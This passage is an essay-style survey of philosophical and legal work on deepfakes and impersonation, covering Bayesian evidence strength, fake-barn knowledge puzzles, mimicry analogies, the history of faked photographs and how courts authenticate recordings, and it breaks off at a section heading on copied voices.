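*Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (Atencia-Linares and Artiga, 2022) measures how much information a signal carries by its likelihood ratio, the first probability divided by the second. Goldman uses the same kind of ratio to weigh an expert's opinion.

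Fallis uses snakes as an analogy. Coral snakes are venomous and have red, yellow and black stripes. Some king snakes have very similar stripes but no venom, and predators that avoid coral snakes avoid them too. Biologists call this Batesian mimicry. Suppose a wood contains 10 coral snakes and 90 harmless snakes without stripes. A hiker who sees stripes can be certain that the snake is venomous. If 10 of these king snakes replace 10 of the harmless snakes, only half of the striped snakes are venomous. The coral snakes are as dangerous as before, but stripes are weaker evidence of venom because the probability that a harmless snake has them has risen from zero to one in nine.

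Fallis argues that deepfakes affect video in the same way, by making it more likely that a video shows something that never happened. Some viewers will believe the fakes. Others will suspend judgement about genuine videos and so miss truths they would once have learned. Even people who believe a genuine video may have less justification for doing so than before.

### A surprise withdrawal

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from new evidence, shows how much difference this can make. Suppose a bulletin announces that a leading candidate has withdrawn from an election, as the fake RTÉ bulletin did. Before seeing it, a viewer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that she has withdrawn. The real broadcaster will report a withdrawal with probability 95 per cent if she has withdrawn, and by mistake with probability 0.01 per cent if she hasn't. Let q be the probability that,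 if she hasn't withdrawn, an impersonator issues a bulletin that the viewer can't tell from the real thing.

If the story is false, the probability of seeing such a bulletin is about 0.0001 + q, since either the broadcaster or an impersonator could be responsible. Bayes' rule then gives:

P(withdrawal | bulletin) = (0.01 × 0.95) ÷ [0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × (0.0001 + q)]

The table shows the result for four values of q, and what the result would be if the viewer had initially put the chance of a withdrawal at 50%.

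| Chance of a fake (q) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of withdrawal, starting from 1% | Probability of withdrawal, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,500 | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 864 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 94 | 49% | 99% |
| 10% | 9.5 | 9% | 90% |

If there are no impersonators, the bulletin raises the probability of a withdrawal from 1 to 99 per cent. If there is a 1 per cent chance of a fake, the viewer should think the story almost as likely to be false as true. If the chance is 10 per cent, the viewer should think the story is probably false, but the bulletin still carries a good deal of information because it raises the probability of a withdrawal nearly ninefold.

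Someone who half expected the withdrawal, perhaps because newspapers had been predicting it all week, can still believe the bulletin in every row, so surprising claims lose support first. When a story is unlikely and the broadcaster rarely makes mistakes, the odds in the story's favour are roughly its prior probability divided by q. A viewer should therefore believe a startling bulletin only if the event is more likely than a fake report of it. Unfortunately, people most need a trusted broadcaster for startling news, since they could have guessed much of the rest.

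More careful journalism would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining doubt is about authenticity. If the broadcaster never made a mistake, the 49 per cent in the table would rise by about a quarter of a percentage point.

These numbers are illustrative. Published counts of fakes aren't enough to estimate q, because someone would also have to count the occasions when an impersonator could have faked a withdrawal and didn't. The value of q must also vary from claim to claim, because forgers choose what to fake. Somebody who wants to keep voters at home has a reason to invent a candidate's withdrawal but no reason to invent a visit to a primary school. A claim can therefore be vulnerable to doubt both because it is unlikely to begin with and because somebody has a motive to fake it.

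### Fake barns

Viewers can use Bayes' rule to work out how confident to be. Philosophers also ask whether someone who believes a genuine bulletin still *knows* what it reports. Most of them hold that a true belief isn't knowledge if it is true by luck. In a well-known example, Henry is driving through countryside that, unknown to him, is full of barn façades with nothing behind them. He happens to point at the only real barn and says, "There's a barn over there." His eyesight is fine and his belief is true, but many philosophers deny that he knows there is a barn there, because he would have said the same about any of the façades.

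Matthews (2023), in *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, moves the problem to a hospital. Derek, a radiologist, examines a patient's lung scan and correctly concludes that there is no tumour. He doesn't know that a hacker has added fake tumours to all the other scans in the batch. The example is less far-fetched than Henry's countryside. In the experiment that inspired it, radiologists failed to identify fake tumours 90 per cent of the time, and still misdiagnosed 60 per cent of the altered scans after the researchers told them about the fakes.

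One explanation of what Henry and Derek lack is that knowledge requires the ability to rule out relevant alternatives. To know that a bird in the garden is a goldfinch, a person may need to be able to rule out that it is a canary. The philosopher Barry Stroud pointed out that some of these alternatives are compatible with the belief being true. Someone who has taken a hallucinogenic drug and seems to see leaves all over the bed can't know they are there without ruling out a hallucination, even if the bed really is covered in leaves. Similarly, a bulletin could be fake even if the candidate has withdrawn, so a viewer may have to rule out a fake to know about the withdrawal.

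Other explanations depend on what could have happened. A belief is "safe" if the person could not easily have been wrong in holding it, and "sensitive" if the person would not have held it had it been false. If a forger would have put out the same bulletin anyway, a viewer's belief in the genuine one is neither safe nor sensitive. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Problems of Safe Belief* warns that people might soon lose any claim to know what they watch online.

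Whether that follows depends on how many fakes it takes. In Matthews's second version of the hospital case, only one scan in the batch is fake. On Duncan Pritchard's theory of knowledge, a risk depends on how little would have to change for things to go wrong, however improbable that is. A lottery ticket will almost certainly lose, but very little would have to change for it to win. Derek could just as easily have picked up the one fake scan, so on Matthews's reading of Pritchard he doesn't know that the genuine scan is clear. The same reasoning would rule out knowledge from online videos in general. To avoid this result, Matthews suggests John Greco's more tolerant theory, on which eyesight can provide knowledge if it is almost always accurate in the surroundings where a person uses it.

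Greco's answer fits the arithmetic better. A single fake in a large batch makes each scan slightly weaker evidence, and it would be odd to treat that batch like one full of fakes. Not everyone shares the original intuition about barns, either. Matthews cites several studies in which some people said that the driver did know. The claim that fakes destroy knowledge altogether therefore holds only if there are a great many fakes or the theory of knowledge is very strict, while Fallis's claim that they weaken evidence depends on neither condition.

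### Fakes that exist, could exist or probably will

In the wood, the strength of the evidence depended on how many king snakes lived there. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, calls the corresponding idea about online fakes the existence view. On this view, genuine videos provide weaker support because relevant, convincing fakes are actually in circulation. Harris objects with a case in which voters nearly believe a fake. Just before an election, they see a genuine video of a politician using a slur. No fake of that kind exists, but the politician's opponents had been about to make one and cancelled the plan only because the real video appeared. It seems to matter that voters came so close to believing a fake, but a count of existing fakes would not reflect this.

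On the ability view, a genuine signal is weakened if somebody could make a convincing fake. Banknotes offer some support for this. If a currency is very easy to forge, a note's appearance is poor evidence that it is genuine, even if nobody has forged any yet. But the view would undermine far too much evidence. People are always able to lie, and a great many can doctor a photograph, yet we still learn things from testimony and photographs. Film-makers could produce convincing fake footage, at great expense, long before deepfakes, so the ability alone can't explain why the threat has grown. The view also can't explain why some content is more suspect than other content. A video of a politician using a slur seems much more open to doubt than one of a politician uttering a platitude, though both are equally easy to fake.

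Harris therefore defends a propensity view, in which the threat depends on how prone a particular environment is to relevant, convincing fakes. That depends partly on how able and motivated people are to put fakes there, and others are to remove them. Automated systems can also add fakes. On this view, cheap software matters because it makes faking worthwhile for more people. If everyone had the software but no one would use it to deceive, video would still be good evidence. The view also explains why we should be more careful about political videos than about videos of our friends, unless our friends include pranksters with the right technical skills.

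In the withdrawal example, q is a propensity in this sense. It can be well above zero before anyone has made a fake bulletin, and it can be close to zero where everyone could make one but nobody wants to.

Harris argues that a slur's lower prior probability is not the only reason a video of it is more vulnerable than a video of a platitude. The video of the slur would still be more vulnerable if a slur from that politician were no surprise, or if the platitude were replaced with an unusual idiom. Suppose the other figures stay the same and an odd idiom has a prior probability of 1 per cent. Nobody has a reason to fake it, so q is about zero and a viewer can be 99 per cent sure that the politician said it. If a foul-mouthed politician had a 50 per cent chance of using the slur and there was a 10 per cent chance of a fake, the viewer could be only 90 per cent sure.

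### Which fakes matter to whom

All three views need to limit which fakes count. When Harris was writing, the vast majority of deepfakes were pornographic, and they gave viewers little reason to doubt a video of a politician giving a speech. Similarly, fake barns give a driver a reason to doubt barns, but not tractors or cows. The exact limit is much harder to set. A fake of one Irish newsreader might bear on other videos of her, on everything that appears to come from RTÉ, or on news about elections anywhere. Harris knows of no principled way to choose, and connects this to the reference class problem, which arises because any event belongs to many groups with different frequencies. The choice of group can determine whether a viewer should believe a video. If 10 per cent of videos in one group are fake and 0.01 per cent in another, the surprise withdrawal has a probability of 9 per cent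 or 98 per cent, depending on which group the viewer uses.

To weaken a genuine signal, fakes also have to be likely to turn up where people are looking. Harris imagines a billionaire who fills inaccessible underground bunkers with barn façades, which don't threaten anyone's knowledge of barns on the surface. A deepfake that never leaves its maker's computer is harmless in the same way. Platforms can therefore protect what their users know by removing fakes, even though they can't stop people from making them. For the same reason, q may be much lower on a broadcaster's own website than on an unfamiliar Facebook page.

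How convincing an imitation is depends on the audience. A snake specialist who can tell a king snake from a coral snake isn't misled by the mimicry. A viewer who is good at spotting fakes has a similar advantage, but it may not be enough when the news is surprising. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a fake and the viewer would spot nine out of ten, the chance of an undetected fake is still 1 per cent, which leaves the probability of the withdrawal at 49 per cent. Spotting fakes may also get harder. Fallis told Northeastern Global News that AI tools and the technical defences against deepfakes were in an "arms race".

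A fake does not have to look good to be convincing. *Deepfakes and Political Misinformation in U.S. Elections* (Sorell, 2022) gives the example of a genuine recording that the actress Ambra Battilana Gutierrez secretly made of the film producer Harvey Weinstein. Its poor sound made it more believable, because people expect poor sound from a hidden microphone. A polished recording of the same conversation might have seemed staged. A forger who wants to show secret wrongdoing therefore does not need high quality, and viewers who treat bad sound or a blurred picture as a sign of a fake will sometimes be wrong.

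Sorell mainly disputes Fallis's suggestion that many deepfakes in a shared pool of video make video in general less reliable. Sorell first objects that some deepfakes are benign. An educational film might use a deepfake of Franklin Roosevelt to show him doing things he really did. Even if copies of it became nearly as common as genuine photographs of him, nobody would know less about Roosevelt. Other fakes never reach the people they might mislead. Deepfakes on a server in Antarctica matter less to a Londoner than ones on the social media sites the Londoner visits. Even when people can easily see a fake, they may have no interest in it, as with a video of a minor actor in a Moldovan television drama. Or they may not understand it, as when someone who knows no Thai sees a dance considered disgraceful in Thailand.

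These are good objections to the loose claim that deepfakes weaken all video as evidence, but the likelihood ratio already allows for some of them. The Roosevelt film makes viewers more likely to see events that never happened only where it invents small talk between the Allied leaders, and there it is poor evidence. Fakes in Antarctica don't change what a Londoner is likely to see. The Moldovan actor is a different case, because fakes do weaken the evidence from videos of that actor, but people who would never have used that evidence lose nothing. The damage from fakes therefore depends on how much people rely on the source as well as on how much information its messages lose. Many people rely on newsreaders and doctors, so fakes of them can still do a lot of damage.

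Sorell accepts that fakes of celebrities and leading politicians are more likely to do damage. But so much gossip about them already circulates that it may drown out a fake, and people may hesitate to take anything about them at face value. Fallis would count that hesitation as part of the harm, because it also makes people miss true reports. The same goes for strong partisans, who in Sorell's view are hard to convince with a fake that discredits their own side. If they avoid being fooled by dismissing every damaging video of their candidate, they also learn nothing from the genuine ones.

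### Why mimicry might limit itself

Atencia-Linares and Artiga accept that deepfakes reduce the information in photographs and videos, but they doubt that the loss is serious. They aim the same reply at Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, who fears that recordings will stop keeping speakers honest. Their argument is that animals have lived with mimicry for a very long time without their signals collapsing, thanks to at least four safeguards:

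- **Common interest.** Nestlings beg when they are hungry, and their parents want to feed them, so neither side gains much from deception.
- **Physical limits.** Funnel-web spiders fight over webs and reveal their weight by making the web vibrate. A spider that is clearly lighter retreats, and it can't easily fake a heavier vibration.
- **Cost.** A peacock needs a lot of energy to grow a large tail, which a weak bird can't spare.
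- **Punishment.** Rhesus monkeys harass a monkey that finds food and doesn't call the others.

Atencia-Linares and Artiga identify four things that help keep photographs accurate. People who share family albums or advertise rooms to rent usually want accurate pictures, as do the people who look at them. Cameras work largely automatically, which limits how much the photographer can change what the picture shows. Faking a picture has generally taken more effort than taking an honest one. Newspapers and scientific journals also punish contributors who fake pictures.

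The safeguards are much weaker against someone who impersonates a trusted source. A thief and a bank customer have no common interest, and punishment works only if somebody can find the forger. The argument that faking takes a lot of effort has weakened most. In 2022, a convincing deepfake took a graphics processor, editing and dubbing skills, considerable time and plenty of high-quality footage. Full Fact has since found hundreds of fake videos directing viewers to a single supplement company, and the people behind them are unlikely to have put that much work into each one. Atencia-Linares and Artiga themselves accept that the signal could fail if dishonest images became as easy to make as honest ones.

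Atencia-Linares and Artiga have a second argument that doesn't require fakes to be rare. An insect wastes only a little effort by visiting a fake flower with no pollen, but it may miss a meal by ignoring a real one. Insects can therefore benefit from visiting flowers even if most of them are fake. But if the fakes are carnivorous, a few may be enough to make visiting a mistake. Similarly, people could sensibly go on trusting video even if fakes outnumbered genuine recordings, provided that most of the fakes were harmless, such as funny clips of cats. Fakes would be a serious threat only if they were both common and harmful to believe, and Atencia-Linares and Artiga say that Fallis has given no reason to expect this.

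That criticism is fair, because the likelihood ratio measures how much a signal has weakened, not how much harm mistakes do. A flood warning with only a 9 per cent chance of being true may still be worth obeying, since leaving home for a night is far better than drowning. A call from the bank telling a customer to move all their savings is more like the carnivorous flower, because a customer who believes a false call could lose everything they have saved. People who impersonate banks and doctors have a reason to choose messages like this, because the victim's loss is often the impersonator's profit.

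Mimics depend on the signal they copy. If predators stopped avoiding striped snakes, a harmless snake would gain nothing from its stripes. Atencia-Linares and Artiga infer that deepfakes can't become too common or too harmful without becoming useless, and they expect genuine and fake images to settle into a stable balance. Similarly, Sorell argues that many deepfakes of one political candidate would probably make each of them less believable.

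Cavedon-Taylor is sceptical that deepfakes will defeat themselves. Internet trolls moved on to worse things, such as publishing people's private details or sending armed police to their homes with a false report, although someone in the early days of the internet might have predicted that trolling would fade once everyone expected it. Even a stable balance could be an uncomfortable one. In the withdrawal example, fakes could settle at a rate that leaves routine news believable but surprising news no more likely to be true than false. An individual forger also has little reason to hold back, since the forger keeps the profit from one more fake while everyone shares the loss of trust.

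The analogy with snakes also leaves out forgers who want the signal to fail. Harris describes a style of propaganda, usually associated with Russia, that spreads incompatible stories until people hesitate to believe anything. Unlike a harmless snake, which needs predators to keep paying attention to stripes, these propagandists would succeed if people stopped paying attention to the news.

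## Can people fall back on trusted sources?

If a video is weak evidence by itself, people can still consider who is showing it to them. Before cameras existed, everyone relied on other people's word for news of distant events. Rini doubts that we could simply do so again, because she thinks recordings have been helping to keep people honest about what they report.

### Recordings as a backstop

People who tell others something imply that they mean it and know what they are talking about. Those who often break these norms of sincerity and competence get a reputation as liars or idiots, and fear of that reputation gives even unscrupulous people a reason to be careful. Rini calls recordings an "epistemic backstop" because they add to this pressure. Recordings can expose false statements, and the chance of being recorded can stop people from making them.

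Richard Nixon is the best-known example of someone exposed by a recording. For months in 1974 he denied any early knowledge of the Watergate cover-up, and his aides repeated the denials publicly. He then had to hand over a tape from June 1972 on which he ordered the CIA to interfere in the FBI's inquiry. Many people who had vouched for him felt betrayed, and he resigned within weeks. In 2018 a reporter accused Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, of sexual harassment. Fukuda denied it, and the reporter released a recording from her phone. He replied that he couldn't tell whether the voice was his, since he only ever heard it through his own body. The public didn't believe him, and he too resigned.

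Rini thinks deterrence matters more. In May 2017 President Trump fired the FBI's director, James Comey, who said he was fired for refusing to help suppress an investigation. Trump tweeted that Comey had better hope there were no "tapes" of their conversations, and admitted a month later that he had none. Rini thinks the tweet made Comey more believable, because someone who suspects there are tapes has a strong reason to tell the truth.

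That reading is plausible, but deterrence is much harder to observe than exposure. Rini only suspects that false statements have become rarer since recording became common, and has no figures to show it. She also limits the claim to public events, because most people don't expect to be recorded at home.

A recording can settle a dispute between witnesses only if it is more than another piece of testimony. Rini draws on Dan Cavedon-Taylor, who argues that a painting is like testimony because we depend on the painter's skill and honesty, whereas looking at a photograph is more like looking at the thing itself. In Berlin, Rini once saw Leo von Klenze's painting of a ruined temple at Agrigento, in Sicily, and felt that something was wrong with it because she had been there. A photograph confirmed that von Klenze had shown the temple from an angle that doesn't exist. A camera also picks up things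 that the person holding it never noticed. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* compares the camera to an extension of the viewer's eyes.

Rini fears that a few public disputes over whether a recording is fake will end this special status. Video would then be only as reliable as whoever made it, like Klenze's painting, and speakers would have less to fear from it. Cavedon-Taylor predicts something slightly different about the digital editing of photographs. If people lose trust in photographs altogether, they will need positive reasons to think a particular one is reliable, and they will learn from it by inference. That is closer to the position of the viewer in the withdrawal example, who has to weigh the story against the chance of a fake.

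Impersonation makes the loss worse because victims also use genuine recordings to prove that a message isn't theirs. The children's doctor David Taylor-Robinson could point to the real conference talk that somebody had used to make the fake about menopause. That helps only if people accept that the footage of the talk is real.

### Why faked photographs did not end trust

The usual reply to Rini is that video was never enough on its own to show what happened. Harris, in *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*, borrows a thought experiment from Barry Stroud, in which a man wakes up locked in a room full of televisions. He can compare the screens, but he can't check any of them against the world outside. Unlike him, we can go and look at some things for ourselves. But nobody can do that for every clip on the evening news, and comparing clips won't help much if AI can produce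 any number of consistent fakes.

Stroud's room is a version of an old puzzle about the senses. René Descartes asked how we can know that a demon isn't deceiving our senses, and answered that God, being perfect, would not allow it. Few philosophers accept this answer, but Harris thinks its structure is useful. Nothing in a video guarantees its accuracy, so the guarantee has to come from outside, and trusted sources can supply it. The same clip is strong evidence if it comes from a reputable news organisation but weak evidence if it comes from an anonymous account, however real it looks. Harris adds that this was true before deepfakes, because people could already slow footage down, hire a lookalike or give a clip a false caption.

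The history of photography supports this. *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (Habgood-Coote, 2023) collects cases of manipulated photographs from almost the beginning of the medium. Nineteenth-century landscape photographers pasted in skies from other negatives, often reusing the same sky. In the 1860s William Mumler sold portraits in which the sitter's dead relatives appeared as ghosts. A New York newspaper asked in response in 1869, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" After the fall of the Paris Commune in 1871, Eugène Appert photographed actors in posed scenes of atrocities and replaced their heads with those of real Communards. He sold the results as genuine photographs, with dates and lists of the people shown.

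Newspapers were no better for a long time. American reporters in the 1880s freely added invented details to their stories, and "fake" was a neutral word for doing so. By the late 1890s, journalists who wanted a reputation for facts were using it as an insult. News photographers later did too, and faking a picture came to be something that could damage a photographer's reputation. The philosopher Dominic Lopes thinks this is why people still trust news photographs, even though digital editing is easy. In photography meant to inform, manipulation is unprofessional and colleagues punish it.

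Habgood-Coote rejects the choice Rini offers between trusting our eyes and trusting the person with the camera. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on a practice of designing, making and maintaining thermometers, and on people in that practice mostly following its rules, rather than on any particular factory worker. On this account, we rely on recordings in the same way. Plenty of people were already breaking the rules of recording, so deepfakes make the practice somewhat less reliable without changing what kind of practice it is.

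Rini expected the comparison with photographs and gave several reasons to think that video is different. People find it more gripping, and software can produce fakes in bulk and to order. In 2016 a reporter said that Donald Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, had grabbed her arm, and the campaign answered that no camera had caught it. Journalists then found two videos that showed it from different angles. The videos were convincing because nobody could have faked matching footage so quickly, but that assumption is much weaker now than when Rini wrote in 2020.

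Her remaining reason is that video had supported trust in photographs, because anyone who doubted a picture could ask to see the footage. That may help explain why Photoshop did so little damage. But news photographers began to build their reputation when film was new and no more reliable than photography. Some footage of the Spanish-American War in 1898, for example, showed naval battles staged with toy boats.

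Habgood-Coote's history therefore gives good reason to think that trust can survive a medium that is easy to fake. But the reply's description of most deepfakes as obviously clumsy is now outdated. It fits the reply's examples, the 2022 fakes of Volodymyr Zelensky and Vladimir Putin, but not the fake RTÉ bulletin.

### The collapse argument

Harris and Habgood-Coote mainly address the worry about whether footage is genuine. Their answer assumes that viewers can tell when a trusted source is vouching for it, which an impersonator tries to prevent. *Deepest Fakes* (Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky, 2026), a law review article, gives an example based on an earlier paper by Harris. A clip on TikTok could show a fake CNN anchor introducing a fake video. A viewer who asks who vouches for the video would see a familiar newsreader doing so, but the footage of the newsreader is fake too.

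Worries of this kind can be put together into an argument that trust by source has collapsed:

1. People identify trusted sources by surface cues, such as a face, a voice, a logo or a phone number.
2. Anyone can now copy those cues cheaply.
3. People have no other affordable way to identify a source.
4. Therefore, trusting a message because of its apparent source no longer tracks reliability.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises cover only what impersonators *can* do. Anybody could send a fake reminder about a dental appointment, but hardly anyone has a reason to, so a patient who trusts the reminder will nearly always be right. The argument also needs a premise about how often impersonators actually copy a source, compared with how often the source sends such messages itself. As the withdrawal example showed, a small chance of a fake is enough to undermine surprising news.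 The argument could therefore hold for an urgent call from the bank's fraud department but not for the bank's monthly statement.

The three premises are also open to objection, and each objection works better for some sources than for others.

### Appearance and channel

People can identify a source by the channel it comes through, as well as by how it looks and sounds. Someone who selects RTÉ on their television knows who is broadcasting even if they don't recognise the newsreader. Harris uses this point to respond to the fake anchor example in the earlier paper that Diamantis and colleagues discuss. A forger can copy CNN's logo but can't easily get a video into CNN's own broadcast, so people can watch CNN on its own channel instead of on TikTok.

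This is a good answer for people who go to the source. It is less useful to people who wait for news to reach them, because a social media feed shows them posts from broadcasters, forgers and relatives in the same place. Some channels are also easy to fake, such as the number on the phone's display that the bank customer relied on. Content Credentials, signed records that can travel with a file, are meant to give people a similar way to check a clip that has left its original channel.

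Diamantis and colleagues object that knowing the channel doesn't help the source itself judge footage. CNN can rely on what its own crews film, but it also receives footage from strangers and has to decide what to broadcast. If it airs a fake, even viewers who made sure they were watching the real CNN will see it. The broadcast would be authentic, but the viewers would have misjudged how reliable CNN was on that occasion.

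### Making forgery expensive

Software for copying a face costs very little, but a forger may be punished for using it. Lopes and Habgood-Coote say that people punish fakery. For example, a broadcaster can dismiss a reporter who invents footage, and other broadcasters may then refuse to hire that reporter.

Professional norms, however, bind only members of the profession. RTÉ could sack Sharon Ní Bheoláin for making a false announcement, but it has no such power over a stranger who makes one using her face. Norms of this kind therefore support reliability much more than authenticity. The norms that cleaned up news photography gave readers better reason to think that a newspaper's pictures were accurate, but no new way to tell whether a page really came from that newspaper.

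Diamantis and colleagues make the related objection that people can enforce a rule against passing off fakes only if they can tell which recordings are fake, and that this may become impossible. This seems too strong for impersonation, because the person in the recording can say that the event never happened, so exposing an impersonator doesn't always require studying the recording. Finding the forger is harder. Someone selling a supplement has to give buyers a way to pay, which is a possible lead, although Wellness Nest denied any connection with the accounts that sent it customers. Someone who only wants to disrupt an election doesn't need to collect payments, so investigators wouldn't have that lead.

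Habgood-Coote suggests removing the money from deepfake pornography, banning the forums where people share fakes, and taking down free tools for making them. Closing a forum is realistic, but software that thousands of people have already copied is very hard to withdraw. A more encouraging precedent is the hashtag #YourSlipIsShowing, which Shafiqah Hudson and I'Nasah Crockett started in 2014 to expose Twitter accounts whose owners were pretending to be Black. They relied on people who knew the real thing well enough to recognise a poor copy, so they needed no detection software. These accounts mostly imitated a kind of person rather than a particular individual, but the method would suit both.

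### Checking sources against one another

The premise that people have no other practical way to identify a source seems weakest for public news. Barry Scannell, the lawyer who saw the fake RTÉ bulletin, looked for the story on RTÉ's website and other news sites, which took no special skill. His check also shows why Rini may be wrong to think that testimony must be regulated by something more reliable than testimony. Habgood-Coote suggests that people may instead calibrate different sources against one another, with none of them serving as the foundation. If so, it would be less disastrous for video to become one more fallible source.

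The absence of other reports can also be informative. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has written about people who doubt a story because they think they would have heard it by now if it were true. These people are relying on a whole system for spreading news rather than on any one newspaper or friend, and they assume that system is quick enough that a leading candidate's withdrawal couldn't stay on a single Facebook page for long.

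This only works if the sources are separate, which the three people in the fake bulletin were not. To pass Scannell's check, a forger would also have needed to get the story onto RTÉ's website and several other sites.

Comparing sources helps much less with private messages. If a customer gets a message, apparently from their bank, that someone is emptying their account, no newspaper will have reported it. If a patient hears what sounds like their doctor telling them to stop taking a drug, only the doctor or someone at the surgery can confirm it. The patient can ring the surgery, but that means trying the same source again through a better channel, and it depends on someone answering.

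Checking also takes time. Two minutes is not much to spend on a startling bulletin, but nobody will spend it on every item in a feed. People judge claims by their source to avoid this kind of work. They do have a practical way to check, contrary to the collapse argument, but they can use it for only a few messages, and they have to notice which ones need it.

### Whose fault is misplaced trust?

Levy holds that relying on what others say is usually rational, and that when it leads people to false beliefs, the cause is generally a polluted environment rather than carelessness. An environment is polluted when unreliable sources carry the marks people use to recognise reliable ones. This view extends Levy's earlier account of climate scepticism.

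Impersonation fits this account even better than climate scepticism does. The bank customer reasoned soundly about an excellent source, but a thief had copied the marks that identify the bank. On Levy's view, it would be better to rid the phone network of fraudulent calls than to lecture the customer about critical thinking.

One objection is that this excuses too much. If we can always blame the surroundings for a mistake, it is hard to say what would count as irrational deference. The pollution is also publicly known. Someone who has read about cloned voices has evidence that a familiar voice is a less reliable sign of who is speaking than it used to be, and would be irrational to trust it exactly as before.

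Levy could reply that a general warning doesn't tell anyone which calls are fake, and that a person who starts to doubt every call will miss true warnings. Warnings about fakes also come from sources that people have to trust. Diamantis and colleagues similarly note that we learn about deepfakes partly from digital media, so trusting digital media gives us a reason to distrust it.

The answer is convincing for most messages, but not for a demand to move all one's savings within the hour, when a general warning is enough reason to ring back. Even then, the customer does not deserve all the blame. A phone company that lets a thief display the bank's number makes it much easier for thousands of people to make the same mistake, and it is better able than any of them to prevent it.

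### How courts handle evidence that could be fake

Courts can't ignore a doubtful recording as a viewer can, because somebody's liberty or money may depend on it. Diamantis and colleagues consider how courts would cope with "deepest fakes", which cost nothing to make and which nobody can tell from genuine recordings by examining their content. Authenticating a video by examining it would then be circular. A fake would differ from a genuine recording only in showing something that never happened, so a party would have to prove the event to authenticate the video meant to prove it.

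They answer that courts have always dealt with evidence of this kind, since any witness can lie. In the eleventh century, a court might have left the matter to God by having a man accused of stealing a horse carry a hot iron for nine paces, then inspecting his hands for infection three days later. The Church withdrew its support from such ordeals in 1215. For centuries afterwards, courts preferred sealed documents and refused to hear many witnesses they thought likely to lie, including the parties themselves, their spouses, convicted criminals and atheists. Legislators began to abolish these exclusions in the 1840s.

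Courts today let nearly everyone testify, even though people in experiments tell lies from truth only about 54 per cent of the time, and watching a witness's manner may do more harm than good. A trial gives jurors context, because each side looks for facts that contradict the other's witnesses and questions those witnesses in front of the jury. Diamantis and colleagues claim only that courts have long managed this way without giving up on testimony, not that it always works.

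Photographs eventually came under the same system. In 1881 New York's highest court compared a photograph to a painted portrait, which a jury could see if a witness confirmed that it was a good likeness. American courts still admit many pictures on this basis, as illustrations of a witness's testimony. They also admit some recordings as evidence in their own right, under the "silent witness" theory. If a camera films a bank robbery while the staff are locked in the vault, no witness can confirm that the film matches what they saw, so someone who knows the system explains how it works and who has handled the film since. Under either approach, a witness has to vouch for the picture or recording, and the other side can question that witness.

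Diamantis and colleagues give the example of a passer-by who was filming her dog doing a trick and happened to record a car crash at a junction. The video shows that one driver had a green light, which she didn't notice at the time. In court, she says that she used her phone's ordinary settings and that the video hasn't changed since, and she produces the phone, which still has an identical copy. Software could have generated the whole scene, but she would have had to make the fake, store it on her phone and lie under oath over a dispute between strangers. The jury therefore has good reason to believe the video without studying the pixels.

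That case is easy because the witness has nothing to gain, but the person who presents a recording is often one of the parties. In a British custody case, a mother used faked audio to make her former husband seem dangerous to their children. Courts do punish perjury, but they don't do so often.

The legal test for admitting recordings can adapt to voice cloning without new legislation. In American federal courts, whoever offers a recording must produce enough evidence for a jury to find that it is probably what they say it is. A recorded confession might once have passed because the voice sounded like the defendant's. As jurors learn about cloned voices, the same recording will need more support, such as testimony from someone who was in the room.

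Diamantis and colleagues conclude that Rini has the relationship backwards, and that human testimony can restore trust in video. This is persuasive in a courtroom, partly because nobody doubts who the witness is. The dog owner gives her name and sits in front of people who can ask her to prove it, so the court knows who is speaking before it decides whether to believe her. A person watching the fake RTÉ bulletin may know how far to trust RTÉ without knowing whether the bulletin came from RTÉ.

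### What audiences have instead of a trial

Ordinary audiences can't put anyone under oath or demand to see the phone that recorded a video. In court, a party has to authenticate a video before the jury may rely on it, and the other side can reply before the verdict. On social media, anyone can post a video without authenticating it first, and a reply may come hours later or reach different people.

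Some people in public life have a reason to expose fakes, much as opposing lawyers do in court. If a fake shows a candidate withdrawing, the candidate has every reason to deny it at once, and rival news outlets have a reason to point out each other's mistakes. This works best for well-known people during a contest. Taylor-Robinson had no opponent watching for errors, and found out that he was on TikTok only because a colleague happened to mention it. People who received the messages sent in Marco Rubio's name had to judge on their own whether they were real.

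Jurors also have to hear both sides, whereas audiences choose whom to listen to. Levy points out that people who start with bad sources tend to find more of them. Harris accepts that trust can fail in this way. The 1969 Moon landing broadcast came from widely trusted sources, but some viewers still decided it was shot on a film set. Other people trust a source so firmly that they overlook obvious signs of tampering.

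A newsroom is the closest thing to a trial that most people can use. Journalists can ask who filmed a clip, talk to that person, look at the original file and compare it with other witnesses' accounts. Viewers then only have to recognise the news organisation, which is easier than judging every clip it shows. In *Pyrite or Panic?*, Wilde (2025) similarly argues for improving institutional backstops instead of digital ones.

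This makes people depend heavily on institutions. Tech Policy Press warns that a certificate of authenticity is useless to people who distrust its issuer, and that the institutions that might issue one are growing weaker. Habgood-Coote worries instead that rushing to defend established outlets makes it easy to forget their faults, which may need correcting even when the outlets are authentic. Until the 1980s, for example, manufacturers and printers set up photographic film and colour charts to suit white skin, so respectable photographers who had faked nothing produced pictures in which darker faces disappeared into shadow.

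Diamantis and colleagues expect people to become better judges of recordings as they learn not to trust them automatically, and over several decades that may well happen. Rini is more worried about the years while people are still learning. Nobody alive has had to judge public events without recordings to settle arguments, and she thinks people may become too credulous or too suspicious. The history of news photography suggests the learning can be slow. Reporters had turned "fake" into an insult by the late 1890s, but in the 1920s the *New York Evening Graphic* was still illustrating the news with composite pictures of scenes that had never been photographed.

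## Whether audiences spot impersonation and whether it persuades them

Viewers of the fake RTÉ bulletin could differ in whether they noticed it was fake, whether they found the report credible, and whether they came to believe that Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. These outcomes often go together, but not always. A viewer who suspects nothing may still think the newsroom has made a mistake, and one who spots the fake may still come away feeling that Connolly's campaign is in trouble. We therefore can't infer all three outcomes from an experiment that measured only one.

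### Copied voices

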